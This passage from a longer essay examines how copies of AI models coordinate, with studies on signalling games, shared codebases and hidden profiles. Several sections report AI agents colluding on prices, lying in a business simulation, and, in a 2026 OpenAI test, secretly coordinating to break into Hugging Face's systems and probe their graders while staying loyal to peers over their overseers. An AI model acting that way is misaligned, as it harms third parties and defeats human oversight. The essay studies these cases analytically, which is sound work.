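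Although no sensible commander gives subordinates contradictory orders, separate users of one model could do so without knowing about one another, and so could a lead copy that has lost track of what it told an earlier helper. Conflicting instructions are enough to set copies against each other, without the different ambitions that such a quarrel required among Napoleon's marshals. A lead copy could probably prevent much of this by telling each helper who else is working on the job and what to do if their orders clash.

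### Copies that would not compete

Anthropic also tested copies that had a reason to compete. It placed three to eight of them in a market as sellers who all paid the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until almost no profit is left.

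When the copies had a private channel, they began to collude on prices almost at once. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war would only reduce everyone's margin, and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, they used the public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

The price fixing has a simpler explanation than Hofstadter's argument. The game had many rounds, so a seller who undercut the others could expect them to undercut it later. Human sellers with nothing in common also fix prices for that reason. Being copies may have made it easier, since each could guess what the others would charge, but Anthropic didn't report a comparison with mixed groups of models that would settle whether it did.

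Anderson reports that Claude models formed illegal cartels and lied in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of competing businesses, and that Anthropic traced this to training in running a business and in resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for a later model, the behaviour disappeared. By changing the training, a developer can change the character of all the copies at once, for better or worse, whereas a commander has to worry about each subordinate's character separately.

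### Loyal to one another

A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security tasks and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released.

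OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the break-in. Many had tasks that were impossible as assigned, and most of the agents that joined the break-in were trying to learn how OpenAI would grade their work.

The agents treated one another better than Napoleon's marshals did in Spain. They shared what they found, usually without asking for anything in return. The agent that opened the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more of its computing budget left. Many agents did experiments that could end their own runs so that the others could learn from the results, and some runs did end that way. METR looked for free-riding, where an agent takes help with its own task but leaves the general work to others,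 and didn't notice any.

The agents' generosity had limits. Coordinators looked for volunteers among agents that had little time left or thought they had already been disqualified, and some coordinators pressed hard. One agent agreed to an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours, until another told it that it had no score left to lose and should keep its promise. It seems to have gone ahead, though METR could not confirm this. The agent that had thought of one such experiment prepared its own version but dropped it minutes before the end because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

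Shared aims did not make co-operation smooth either. The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared work, and sometimes this worked. One agent found that a file another agent was responsible for had disappeared. It announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file, and the owner later thanked it. But another agent gave the rest only about forty seconds to veto a risky step, and a third complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages with codes only they could produce.

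In *Help peer*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke denies that any of this came from a shared identity. He quotes an agent that reasoned "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit" and then added that the group might still find something useful to all. He thinks the agent was looking for a reason why helping would benefit it, which it would not need if it regarded the other copies' tasks as its own. METR's count of motives partly supports him. Of 100 agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the marking worked and only 21 in helping their peers. But other agents called their help altruistic and said it would do nothing for them, which is hard to reconcile with his interpretation. METR's report may overstate this altruism, because METR had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent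 they were reading about.

Goedecke also argues against wanting stronger bonds between copies, because if they regarded themselves as one mind, an outsider could win their trust by posing as another copy.

The agents were much less loyal to OpenAI, which had given them their tasks. They often wrote that they didn't have permission for the break-in, but most joined anyway. METR found one agent that judged the break-in malicious and stayed out, and another that avoided the most damaging steps but carried on with the rest. Anderson, writing in August, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report the others or stop them. He quotes one that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

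Copies can be loyal to each other without being loyal to their commander. Marmont's soldiers stayed together as they marched into the allied lines. Patel's imagined company would have the same weakness, as he partly admits when he worries about the shareholders, because a staff made up entirely of copies might work together very well on something the owners don't want.

Developers now train models to work as helpers under a lead copy, and Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks this taught its agents to defer to other agents in general. If that is right, training a model to be a good subordinate also teaches it to take orders from any copy that gives them. He says the UK's AI Security Institute had also found copies of Mythos 5 coordinating without permission across its tests, though he thinks that case was milder.

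### Aims that change during the work

Copies can also start with the same aim and lose it. Goal drift is an AI agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal as it works. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it by giving agents a goal, exposing them to competing goals or having them pursue another goal for a while as a means to the first, and comparing their behaviour with a neutral baseline. They followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about as much text as a novel.

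Every agent drifted more when the task required it to keep adapting over a long period and when its surroundings pushed it towards another goal. Part of the cause seems to be pattern-matching. As the record of its past actions grows, an agent tends more and more to continue the pattern in it, regardless of its initial instructions. A marshal who governs a province for a year may also come to treat keeping it as his job, but he can at least remember that he was sent there for something else.

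Newer models drift less from their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put agents in charge of trades for a simulated hedge fund, with instructions to maximise its profits. Recent models largely kept to that goal under pressure. But when they started with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift instead of correcting it.

This matters a lot for teams of copies, because one copy usually continues another's work from a record it is handed. After the newcomer at OpenAI received the notes, it became the main organiser of the group's projects instead of resuming its assigned task, and for a time it sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The notes can't be the whole explanation, because it had already joined the board and asked for them.

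Long records of past interactions may also make copies worse partners. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had language models play four games of the prisoner's-dilemma type, showing them between 0 and 80 past rounds, and reports that longer recall reduced their intention to co-operate. Each player had its own payoff, so the result applies more to rivals than to a team with one goal.

### Copies that end with the task

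If aims drift as the context grows, it makes sense to apply Shulman's remedy to language models too, ending each copy after a short time or a single task and starting a fresh one for the next. The original could also forbid its copies to make copies of their own, so that errors do not build up from one generation to the next.

Short-lived copies, like Hanson's spurs, lose whatever they did not write down when they end. Each replacement also has to read the background to the job. If that background is 20,000 tokens long, fifty copies will read a million tokens in total just to prepare for work.

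Forbidding helpers to make their own copies also limits the size of the team. If a lead copy can brief and supervise ten helpers, the team has ten helpers, but it would have 110 if each of those could have ten of its own.

A replacement that gets no notes has to find everything out again, while one that gets the full record may inherit the drift along with the facts, as the trading agents did. It is probably best to give the replacement the original order word for word and the findings without the reasoning that led to them, though *Inherited Goal Drift* doesn't settle how much that would help.

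Short lives may also make a copy less likely to stick to its task. In games with a known last round, players often defect at the end because nobody can punish them afterwards, and copies of Llama 4 did this in Long and Teplica's games. At OpenAI, the recruiters approached agents that were nearly out of time because they had the least to lose by abandoning their own work for the group's.

Ending a copy removes only what was in its context. The copies in Anthropic's experiment had conflicting aims from their first minute, so shorter runs would not have prevented the fight. At OpenAI, an earlier set of agents had been leaving one another messages on a board, which the company wiped on 6 July when it replaced the system underneath. The company restarted the tests the next day with new agents that had never seen the old board, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had started a new one.

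## Does a copy read its orders as they were meant?

Copies that want the same thing can still get in one another's way if one misunderstands another's orders. A copy with the lead copy's whole context would nearly always read an order as the lead copy meant it, but a helper copy usually has to guess the background, as Grouchy did when he was ordered toward Wavre.

People who can't ask each other rely on conventions and focal points. A convention, such as stopping at a red light, works because everyone expects everyone else to follow it. Where no convention exists, people look for a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to its payoff. Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station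 probably stood out partly because they came from around New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains arrive there.

Two copies share a background from training, so the same option ought to stand out to both. But what stands out also depends on context, as it did for the people from New Haven. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents with different prompts, roles or partial views of a task may face many equally good actions, and succeed only if they settle on the same one.

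### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using nine small games in which the two players share one score. "Zero-shot" means the players have not trained together or talked beforehand.

In the game they studied most closely, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob's task is to name the animal from the other side of a wall. Alice can end the game for one point. She can also give up five points to remove the wall, and Bob then earns ten by naming the animal he sees, for a total of five. Her third option is to leave the wall in place and turn a light bulb on Bob's side on or leave it off, without losing any points. Bob then either guesses, gaining ten points if he is right and losing ten if he is wrong, or stops and gets half a point.

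Using the light earns the full ten points if both players take "on" to mean the same animal, but nothing in the game favours cat over dog. If Bob guesses, and *p* is the chance that he reads the light as Alice meant it, signalling earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points on average. That beats the safe five points from removing the wall only when *p* is above 75%. Strangers should therefore remove the wall, while copies could reasonably hope to do better.

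Most models did not coordinate reliably with copies of themselves. When one copy played Alice and another played Bob, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 points and Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged −0.75. In seven of the nine games, copies of these two models failed too often for Hayler and colleagues to call them reliable, with failure rates between 4% and 53%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did well with itself because it consistently used "on" for the cat. It did badly with GPT-5.2, which as Bob decided that "on" naturally meant the dog. Gemini signalled even though it had written that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other".

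When Hayler and colleagues then told the models that the other player was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Knowing that the other player was a copy should have helped, since whatever seems natural to one copy ought to seem natural to the other. But each Alice saw only one animal, and her choice seems not to have taken into account what she would have done if she had seen the other.

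Translating the whole game into German, with identical payoffs, also changed several models' choices. Some models had been settling the meaning of the light by alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog in English but *Hund* before *Katze* in German. A lead copy working in English and a helper that has been reading German documents might therefore settle such a question in opposite ways.

In other runs, each model wrote a program that could play both Alice and Bob. The researchers paired each program with itself, with a program written by another copy of the same model, and with programs from other models. These are the average scores in the cat and dog game.

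| Model | One program plays both parts | Programs from two copies | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

A single program does well because one copy decides both what the light means and how Bob will read it. In Ropes's view, Napoleon filled the gaps in his own orders in much the same way. The middle column is the fair test of copies, and its results range from perfect to very poor. Each figure in it comes from only three pairs of programs, so the ranking of the models means little.

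Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, summarise this work as finding that frontier agents coordinate well with copies of their own model but poorly across models. This is right about different models but too generous about copies, given the failures in seven of the nine games. The results do support the claim that copies usually do better than mixed pairs. Among the programs, pairs from the same model scored higher on average than mixed pairs in six of the nine games, the same in two and slightly lower in one.

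Newer models aren't reliably better at this. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time when it reasoned at length and never when it reasoned briefly. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time, however long it reasoned, which is far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Behaving identically can even hurt when two copies need to do different things. Hayler and colleagues mention a video of two Waymo driverless cars at a narrow passage, each holding back to let the other through. This caution works well with human drivers, who usually go first, but two cars that both hold back can wait for each other indefinitely.

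Abrahamsson and colleagues also found that a single sentence in the instructions can decide whether copies work together. They gave four copies of a model short arithmetic tasks and a store for notes, without telling them it was shared. Two of the copies each had half of a calculation and needed the other's half. When the instructions for GPT-6 Astra included "check your workspace again before submitting", at least one copy read another's note in each of the 50 runs. Without those words, this happened in 1 run of 50, because the copies looked at the store once, found it empty and never went back. A lead copy might easily cut such a sentence to save space.

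### Two copies on one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of copies on more realistic work, using 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two copies had to add different features to the same program, and the researchers had checked that the features were compatible. Each copy worked on its own machine and saw only its own feature. The copies could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's code. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features.

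Pairs of copies of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, which involved adding two features. A single copy adding both succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success dropped from 68.6% with two copies to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The copies spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages to each other, which reduced merge conflicts, where two sets of edits to the same lines cannot be combined. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of the runs that opened with a message setting out a plan, and in 51.5% of the others. But the messages didn't increase the number of successful tasks. The copies were fairly good at agreeing where each would edit, and much worse at agreeing what the code should do. In one case they settled exactly which lines each would change but never discussed the values their code would use, and the merged program failed.

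Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures by hand and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to predict the partner | 42% | A copy hears that its partner is adding a piece of code, then works as if the code won't exist |
| Failing to keep promises | 32% | A copy promises a check at lines 100 to 104 and reports it done, but the merged program has no such check |
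| Failing to say what matters | 26% | A copy asks which approach its partner prefers, gets no answer, and both carry on |

Fifty cases are too few for the exact percentages to mean much. But in the largest group, the copy had received the information and didn't act on it, which a clearer message might not have fixed. Khatua and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that training is partly to blame, because models learn to distrust claims they can't check. Such distrust is sensible with a user who may be lying, but the copy also can't check a partner's report about code on another machine.

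These were 2025 models, and some of the results have since improved. *Relic* (2026), a system for organising teams of agents, solved 79.1% of the CooperBench tasks with two equal partners, after excluding tasks found to be broken. On the same tasks, the best earlier pair of equals solved 59.1%, and the best earlier team with a lead solved 74.4%. More of the improvement seems to come from organisation than from newer models. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, one copy working alone solved 26, two copies splitting the work without Relic solved 13, and two copies with Relic solved 28.

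*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap with Claude Opus 4.8. Its tasks come from two programmers who don't know about each other. For example, one wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and the other wants it in descending order, and both need to change the same line. In the tasks where the changes clashed, one copy given both requests satisfied them 62% of the time, while two copies unaware of each other did so 16% of the time. Letting the two copies exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss, because they often raised the right topics but read the messages too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. The researchers had discarded any task that a simple merge would solve, so the 16% reflects the hardest cases more than ordinary work.

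### How often the order is at fault

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) is the usual source for the claim that bad instructions are the main problem. Cemri, Pan and colleagues worked with six expert annotators to study seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. They attributed about 42% of the failures to specification, 37% to misalignment between agents, and 21% to poor checking of the result.

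The 42% includes failures that clearer orders might not have prevented, because "specification" also covers agents that repeat steps or don't know when to stop. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists a later version of the breakdown, in which this category is called system design and accounts for 44.2% of failures. The category includes agents ignoring explicit instructions (11.8% of all failures) and agents not knowing when to stop (12.4%). The failure most like Grouchy's, where an agent acts on an ambiguous order instead of asking about it, is classed under misalignment and makes up 6.8%. Ambiguity may cause more failures than that, because an annotator can mistake an agent that guessed wrong for one that disobeyed.

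### "Follow the enemy and stay in touch with me"

Suppose a lead copy commands an army and sends two detached copies the order "follow the enemy and stay in touch with me". The lead copy fears that the enemy will march west to join an ally. It wants each detached copy to prevent this and to stay near enough to help in a battle, but it includes none of this in the order.

Copy A has just read that enemy wagons are moving east, and its radio works. Copy B has a report of enemy infantry going west, and its radio keeps cutting out.

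| Words in the order | Copy A's reading | Copy B's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the enemy" | The troops with the wagons | The infantry going west |
| "follow" | Keep behind them, however far they go | Keep up with them, and attack if they turn on the lead copy |
| "stay in touch" | Report by radio every hour | Stay within a few hours' march, in case the radio fails |

By evening, copy A is thirty miles to the east and has sent a report every hour. Copy B is roughly where the lead copy wanted it. Both have followed the order sensibly, and each would probably have read it as the other did if given the other's context. Even if two copies have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of the three phrases in the order, and those chances are independent, they will agree on all three only about 73% of the time.

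Copy A could have asked what the order meant, but models often don't ask. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a survey of agent failures, describes an experiment in which models received requests with a necessary detail missing and tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the real one. The lead copy would get no warning that copy A had misread the order, since copy A would truthfully report every hour that it was following the enemy.

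### Remedies and their costs

The lead copy has a quick test that Napoleon lacked. Before sending an order, it can start a fresh copy, show it only the order, and ask what it would do. If the fresh copy plans to chase wagons, the lead copy needs to add the order's purpose. Rereading its own draft is a much weaker test, because the lead copy already has the purpose in its context. The fresh copy can reveal what the order leaves out, but it can't predict every misreading, because the detached copies will later see things it hasn't.

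Fixed message formats make the sender include details it might otherwise forget, such as which enemy force, how far to go and how often to report. *AECP* (2026), a protocol for teams of coding agents, also records what each agent commits to and checks its code against the record, which addresses the broken promises in CooperBench. But a format has fields only for what its designer thought of, and an agent may fill them in wrongly. In an unusually bad case from *MASLab* (2025), a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, ran a system that required replies in a set format, and 57% of the failures on one set of mathematics problems came from wrongly formatted replies rather than wrong answers. Larger models presumably make fewer such mistakes.

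Armies and air traffic controllers ask the receiver to repeat the order back. The CooperBench results support this practice, since in the successful runs where copies divided the work, both copies explicitly confirmed the division. But repeating the words is not enough, because Grouchy could have repeated "move on Wavre" perfectly and still marched the wrong way. The receiver has to state what it is going to do, and preferably what it would do if the enemy turned. Each exchange requires a round trip over a working connection, and the lead copy has to read every reply, which is a lot of reading if it has dozens of helpers.

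Another approach is to give every copy a rule for ambiguity. Hayler and colleagues told their players to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. In the cat and dog game, the copies of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then removed the wall every time and scored exactly five.

The rule made the copies too cautious elsewhere. In a ten-round version of the game, players can agree on a meaning for the signal in the early rounds and use it in the rest. Without the rule, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points, but with it they played safe in every round and got 50. In another game, two players had to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. The rule raised Grok's failure rate from 14% to 30%, as each copy waited for the other to go first. A shorter rule, found by automated search, did better with Grok. It told players to prefer actions that would still make sense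 whichever of several plausible ways their partner read the situation. If copy A had followed that rule, it might have stopped well short of thirty miles.

Developers could also train copies together, rewarding them when the joint work succeeds. Khatua and colleagues expect this to strengthen the good habits that appeared only occasionally in their runs, and they found that rewording the instructions helped very little. But partners that train only with each other tend to develop private conventions that fail with anyone else. If a company updated its lead copy but not the specialists under it, as Patel's company might, the lead and the specialists could stop understanding each other. The people in charge might not understand either of them, which would make the misunderstanding harder to notice.

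## What if each copy sees something different?

Suppose every copy has the same goals as the lead copy and interprets its orders exactly as the lead copy meant them. If the copies then read different files or talk to different customers, each will have information that the others lack, and the right action for one may depend on a fact that only another has seen.

### Teams with one goal

Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s. Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) starts with the team because it is a particularly simple form of organisation. The members of such a team want the same outcome, in the strict sense that Hammond and colleagues use, and agree about how likely different things are, but they control different decisions and may know different facts.

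*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) describes a team whose members are uncertain about some facts but all know how likely each possibility is. Before anyone learns more, the team gives each member a rule that fixes what he will do for each thing he might learn. It chooses the rules together so that their combined result is the best on average. Each member then learns some of the facts and makes his own decision by following his rule.

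Suppose member *i* learns *y*ᵢ and follows the rule *d*ᵢ, and the payoff *u* depends on the true facts *x* and on everyone's decisions. The team chooses *d*₁ to *d*ₙ to make the average of *u*(*x*, *d*₁(*y*₁), …, *d*ₙ(*y*ₙ)) as large as possible. Each rule *d*ᵢ can use only *y*ᵢ, which Arrow calls informational feasibility. A single mind that knew everything could imitate any of the team's possible rules by ignoring what each member would not have known. So on average it does at least as well as the team, and it usually does better when one member's best decision depends on what another has learned.

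In Arrow's own example, each manager controls one resource. This version has two managers and invented numbers. Each manager has between 0 and 100 kilos of his own material, with every amount equally likely, and doesn't know how much the other has. A kilo of each material together makes a product worth $4, and a leftover kilo sells for $1. Someone who knew both amounts would combine equal amounts until one material ran out and sell the rest, earning about $167 on average.

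The managers can't do that. Arrow proves that under their best rules, each manager puts in everything he has up to a common ceiling and sells the rest. With these numbers the ceiling is 50 kilos, and the managers average about $142, compared with $100 if they sold everything.

Two copies of one AI could both work out the 50-kilo ceiling without communicating, which is an advantage over two strangers. But neither can work out how much the other has in its warehouse, and that accounts for all of the missing $25.

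### A march that depends on two facts

The next example is also invented, and closer to Napoleon's trouble. An AI commander facing an enemy army has sent a copy of itself to pursue the enemy's ally. The copy must either keep up the pursuit or march back to the commander. Marching back is right only if a battle has begun and the ally has gone to join it. The commander knows whether a battle has begun, and the copy knows where the ally has gone. The two conditions are independent, and each has an even chance of being true. The right choice scores 10 and the wrong one scores 0.

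| Has a battle begun? (the commander knows) | Has the ally gone to join the enemy? (the copy knows) | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | March to the commander |
| Yes | No | Pursue |
| No | Yes | Pursue |
| No | No | Pursue |

A copy that knows both facts always gets 10. A copy cut off from the commander can see whether the ally has gone, but not whether there is a battle. Half the time the ally has not gone, so the copy pursues and gets 10. The other half of the time the ally has gone, and the right choice depends on whether there is a battle. Either choice is right half the time and gets 5 on average. The copy's overall average is ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5, so it loses a quarter of the payoff even though its reasoning is correct.

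A human marshal who knows both facts but makes the wrong choice one time in five averages 8, which is better than the perfect copy's 7.5. But if the commander's messages reach the copy 60% of the time, the copy averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 9. The copy does better than the marshal whenever more than 20% of the messages reach it.

| Who decides | What he or it knows | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
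| Perfect copy | Both facts | 10 |
| Perfect copy | Its own fact, and the commander's 60% of the time | 9 |
| Marshal who errs one time in five | Both facts | 8 |
| Perfect copy | Its own fact only | 7.5 |
| Marshal who errs one time in five | His own fact only | 6.5 |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the cut-off copy, since a detached marshal seldom knew everything either. In that row, the marshal makes the choice that looks worse to him one time in five, which makes no difference when the two choices look equally good. The copy scores one point higher than he does because it reasons better, but it would gain two and a half points by learning the missing fact. So in this example, a commander should choose a reliable messenger over a better subordinate.

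The size of that gain depends on the odds, and an even chance is the hardest to guess. If there were a 90% chance that a battle had begun, a cut-off copy would march whenever it saw that the ally had gone, and would average 9.5.

### Working out what the commander would do

Grouchy had to guess how Napoleon thought, while a copy can ask itself what it would do in the commander's place. In the march example, the copy can work out the commander's full rule because the two reason in the same way. The rule is to march if both facts are true and otherwise pursue. But the copy has only one of the facts. It doesn't know whether a battle has begun, so it can't tell whether the commander would march or pursue.

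Guessing works better when the commander's actions follow from things that both of them know. Suppose the copy knows that, in the commander's place, it would attack as soon as the roads were dry, and it can see that they are dry. It has good reason to think a battle has begun. If guesses like this are right 80% of the time, the cut-off copy averages ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9, the same as when a messenger gets through 60% of the time. So knowing how the commander thinks can replace some messages, a benefit of copying that the simple version of the example leaves out. This knowledge helps much less if the enemy might have attacked first, because the enemy is not a copy.

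The commander also has trouble deciding what to tell the copy. News of a battle matters to the copy only if the ally has gone, and the commander doesn't know whether it has. If that is the only news, the commander can send it anyway. But a lead copy running a real project may have thousands of facts, and which ones matter to a helper depends on what the helper has found since they separated.

### Planning for everyone in advance

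The lead copy could try to decide, before the copies separate, what each one should do for everything it might see. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, showed how hard it can be to find the best such plan.

The starting point is the Markov decision process, a standard model of one agent acting over time. At each step the agent sees the state of the world, takes an action and collects a reward. The next state depends partly on the action and partly on chance. In a partially observable version, the agent gets only clues about the state. A decentralised version, usually shortened to DEC-POMDP, has several agents, each with its own clues, and the rewards and the next state depend on what all of them do. A plan gives each agent an action for every sequence of clues it might receive. The question is whether any plan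 earns at least a given total reward in a given number of steps.

When one agent sees the state, a computer can answer this in polynomial time, which means that doubling the size of the problem multiplies the work by at most a fixed amount. When one agent gets only clues, the known exact methods can take exponential time, where each small addition to the problem may double the work. When two or more agents get separate clues, the problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess an answer and only had to check it. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method exists for the team's problem. Solving it most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so the work grows roughly as 2 raised to a power that itself grows exponentially.

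Suppose each agent gets one of two possible clues between steps and has two possible actions at each step. Over five steps it could be in any of 31 positions, counting the start, so it has 2³¹ possible plans, or about two billion. Two agents have more than four billion billion possible pairs of plans. Over ten steps, the number of plans for a single agent has 308 digits.

A lone agent has just as many plans to choose from, but it can simplify the choice by planning from one running estimate of how likely each state is, which summarizes everything it has seen. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that team members generally have no single estimate of this kind. Each has to allow for what the others may have seen and what they will do because of it.

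Being identical doesn't remove the difficulty. In the proof, two agents each learn one position on an enormous grid and have to name a tile for it. They lose if the two tiles could not belong to a single valid pattern, for example because the positions are neighbours and the tiles don't match. Neither knows the other's position, so they can be sure of success only if they both use the same valid pattern for the whole grid. Two copies would naturally use the same pattern, but they would still have to find one that is valid everywhere, and copying the agent doesn't help with that.

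All this concerns the best possible plan in the worst case, and a commander can usually manage with a decent plan. Some team problems are also easy. Radner showed that if all the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the cost of a mistake grows with its square, there is a best set of rules in which each member's decision is a linear function of what he sees. But Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that even one-step team problems are NP-hard in general, according to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, so there is probably no fast method that always solves them exactly. Agents that see the same things have a much easier problem, because they can all follow one plan based on their common information, as a single agent would. That is a good argument for Patel's idea of copies that tell one another everything.

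### The fact that only one copy has

Copies that can talk freely don't necessarily tell one another what matters. Anthropic gave groups of four agents what psychologists call a hidden profile, a decision where the facts that everyone knows point to the wrong answer. For example, four people might be choosing between two job candidates. All of them know three good things about Ann and one about Ben, and each also knows one more good thing about Ben that nobody else knows. Each sees three points for Ann and two for Ben, but together they have five for Ben.

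Anthropic had groups of agents discuss two options in hiring, investment or property and then vote. In 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups of the other models, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time, so the decisions were easy for an agent that had all the information.

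Anthropic notes that human groups have the same trouble. They tend to settle on what everyone already knows, while the member with an unusual fact keeps quiet or drops it once the others seem to agree. The agents had the same goal and skill and could communicate, but none of that helped an agent recognize that its unusual fact was the one that mattered. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that more capable models may eventually overcome this problem, though Anthropic found that even its best model had not reached the ceiling.

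In another test, the risk was that an agent would trust false reports. The agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on four scouts, which were scripts written by the researchers. Each reported part of the truth, but one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85% as the lies became more frequent, while that of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell as low as 62%.

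A general instruction can't fix both problems. Training a model to be more suspicious will help it catch more lying scouts, but will also make it quicker to dismiss the one colleague whose fact contradicts the consensus. Training it to be more trusting has the opposite effect.

Copies with the same aims can reasonably lean towards trusting each other, but a copy can pass on somebody else's lie in good faith. If its report names the source, the lead copy can trust the copy and still be suspicious of the source.

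### Three copies and a bomb

In both of Anthropic's tests, any agent could in principle read any message. Li, An and Du (2026) made communication harder in *Sanzaru*, a test named after the three wise monkeys and adapted from a party game about defusing a bomb. Three copies of one model play together, each with a different handicap.

| Role | What it has | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf | A view of the bomb | Hear |
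| Mute | The manual | Speak; it can only send hand symbols |
| Blind | The wire cutters | See the bomb or the symbols |

In the simplest puzzle, Deaf tells Mute that the light on the bomb is green. Mute looks up green in the manual and finds that the red wire is safe to cut. Mute signals this to Deaf with symbols, and Deaf tells Blind which wire to cut. A wrong cut ends the game. The symbols have no agreed meaning at the start, so the copies have to invent a code as they play.

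GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, defused 90% of the bombs when one copy had the view, the manual and the cutters, and 41% when these were divided among three copies. The gap was widest in the puzzles where the light changed colour every round. One copy solved all of these, while the trio solved 28% of the standard ones and none of the harder ones. In one family of standard puzzles, where the player had to remember a sequence of flashes that had scrolled out of view, the single copy and the trio each solved 44%.

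Across the seven models Li and colleagues tested, trios defused 49% of the bombs, with models ranging from 20% for Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Flash to 86% for Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. Gemini's score shows that the channels, though awkward, could carry the information the team needed. Qwen's score rose from 20% to 60% when Li and colleagues let it reason at length. The test did not include the strongest models of 2026.

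Li and colleagues examined all 771 lost games and attributed about 60% of them to communication problems. In 74% of the losses, an agent guessed what a symbol meant and then acted on the guess or passed it on as fact. As in the cat and dog game, copies with the same weights could still interpret a signal differently.

In 67% of the losses, an agent forgot what a team-mate could perceive or do, for instance by describing a wire to Blind by its colour. In 54%, an agent didn't tell a team-mate a fact they needed, for instance by reporting the bomb to Blind but not to Mute. Some losses included both errors, and neither error necessarily decided the game. The figures are approximate because language models classified the errors, and a person reviewed only the cases where the models disagreed.

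### What the splitting costs

In Sanzaru, the copies have to share facts, invent a code and keep up with a changing bomb. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tried to measure how splitting the facts affects performance on its own. They used 32 puzzles, most of which one copy could solve fairly easily with all the information. They split each puzzle's information between two copies of the same model so that neither half was enough, and let the copies exchange plain-text messages for up to 50 rounds. They tested 11 models, from small ones to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored each answer from 0 to 1. The "tax" is the score of one copy with all the information minus the score of the pair.

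The loss could come from the difficulty of combining two half-descriptions, especially if one counts rows from the top and the other from the bottom, or from having to combine them in conversation with another copy. To separate these causes, Sun and colleagues added a third condition, in which a single copy received the same two halves as the pair and combined them alone.

| Type of puzzle | One copy, whole puzzle | One copy, both halves | Two copies, half each | Share of the loss due to working as a pair |
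|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 85% |
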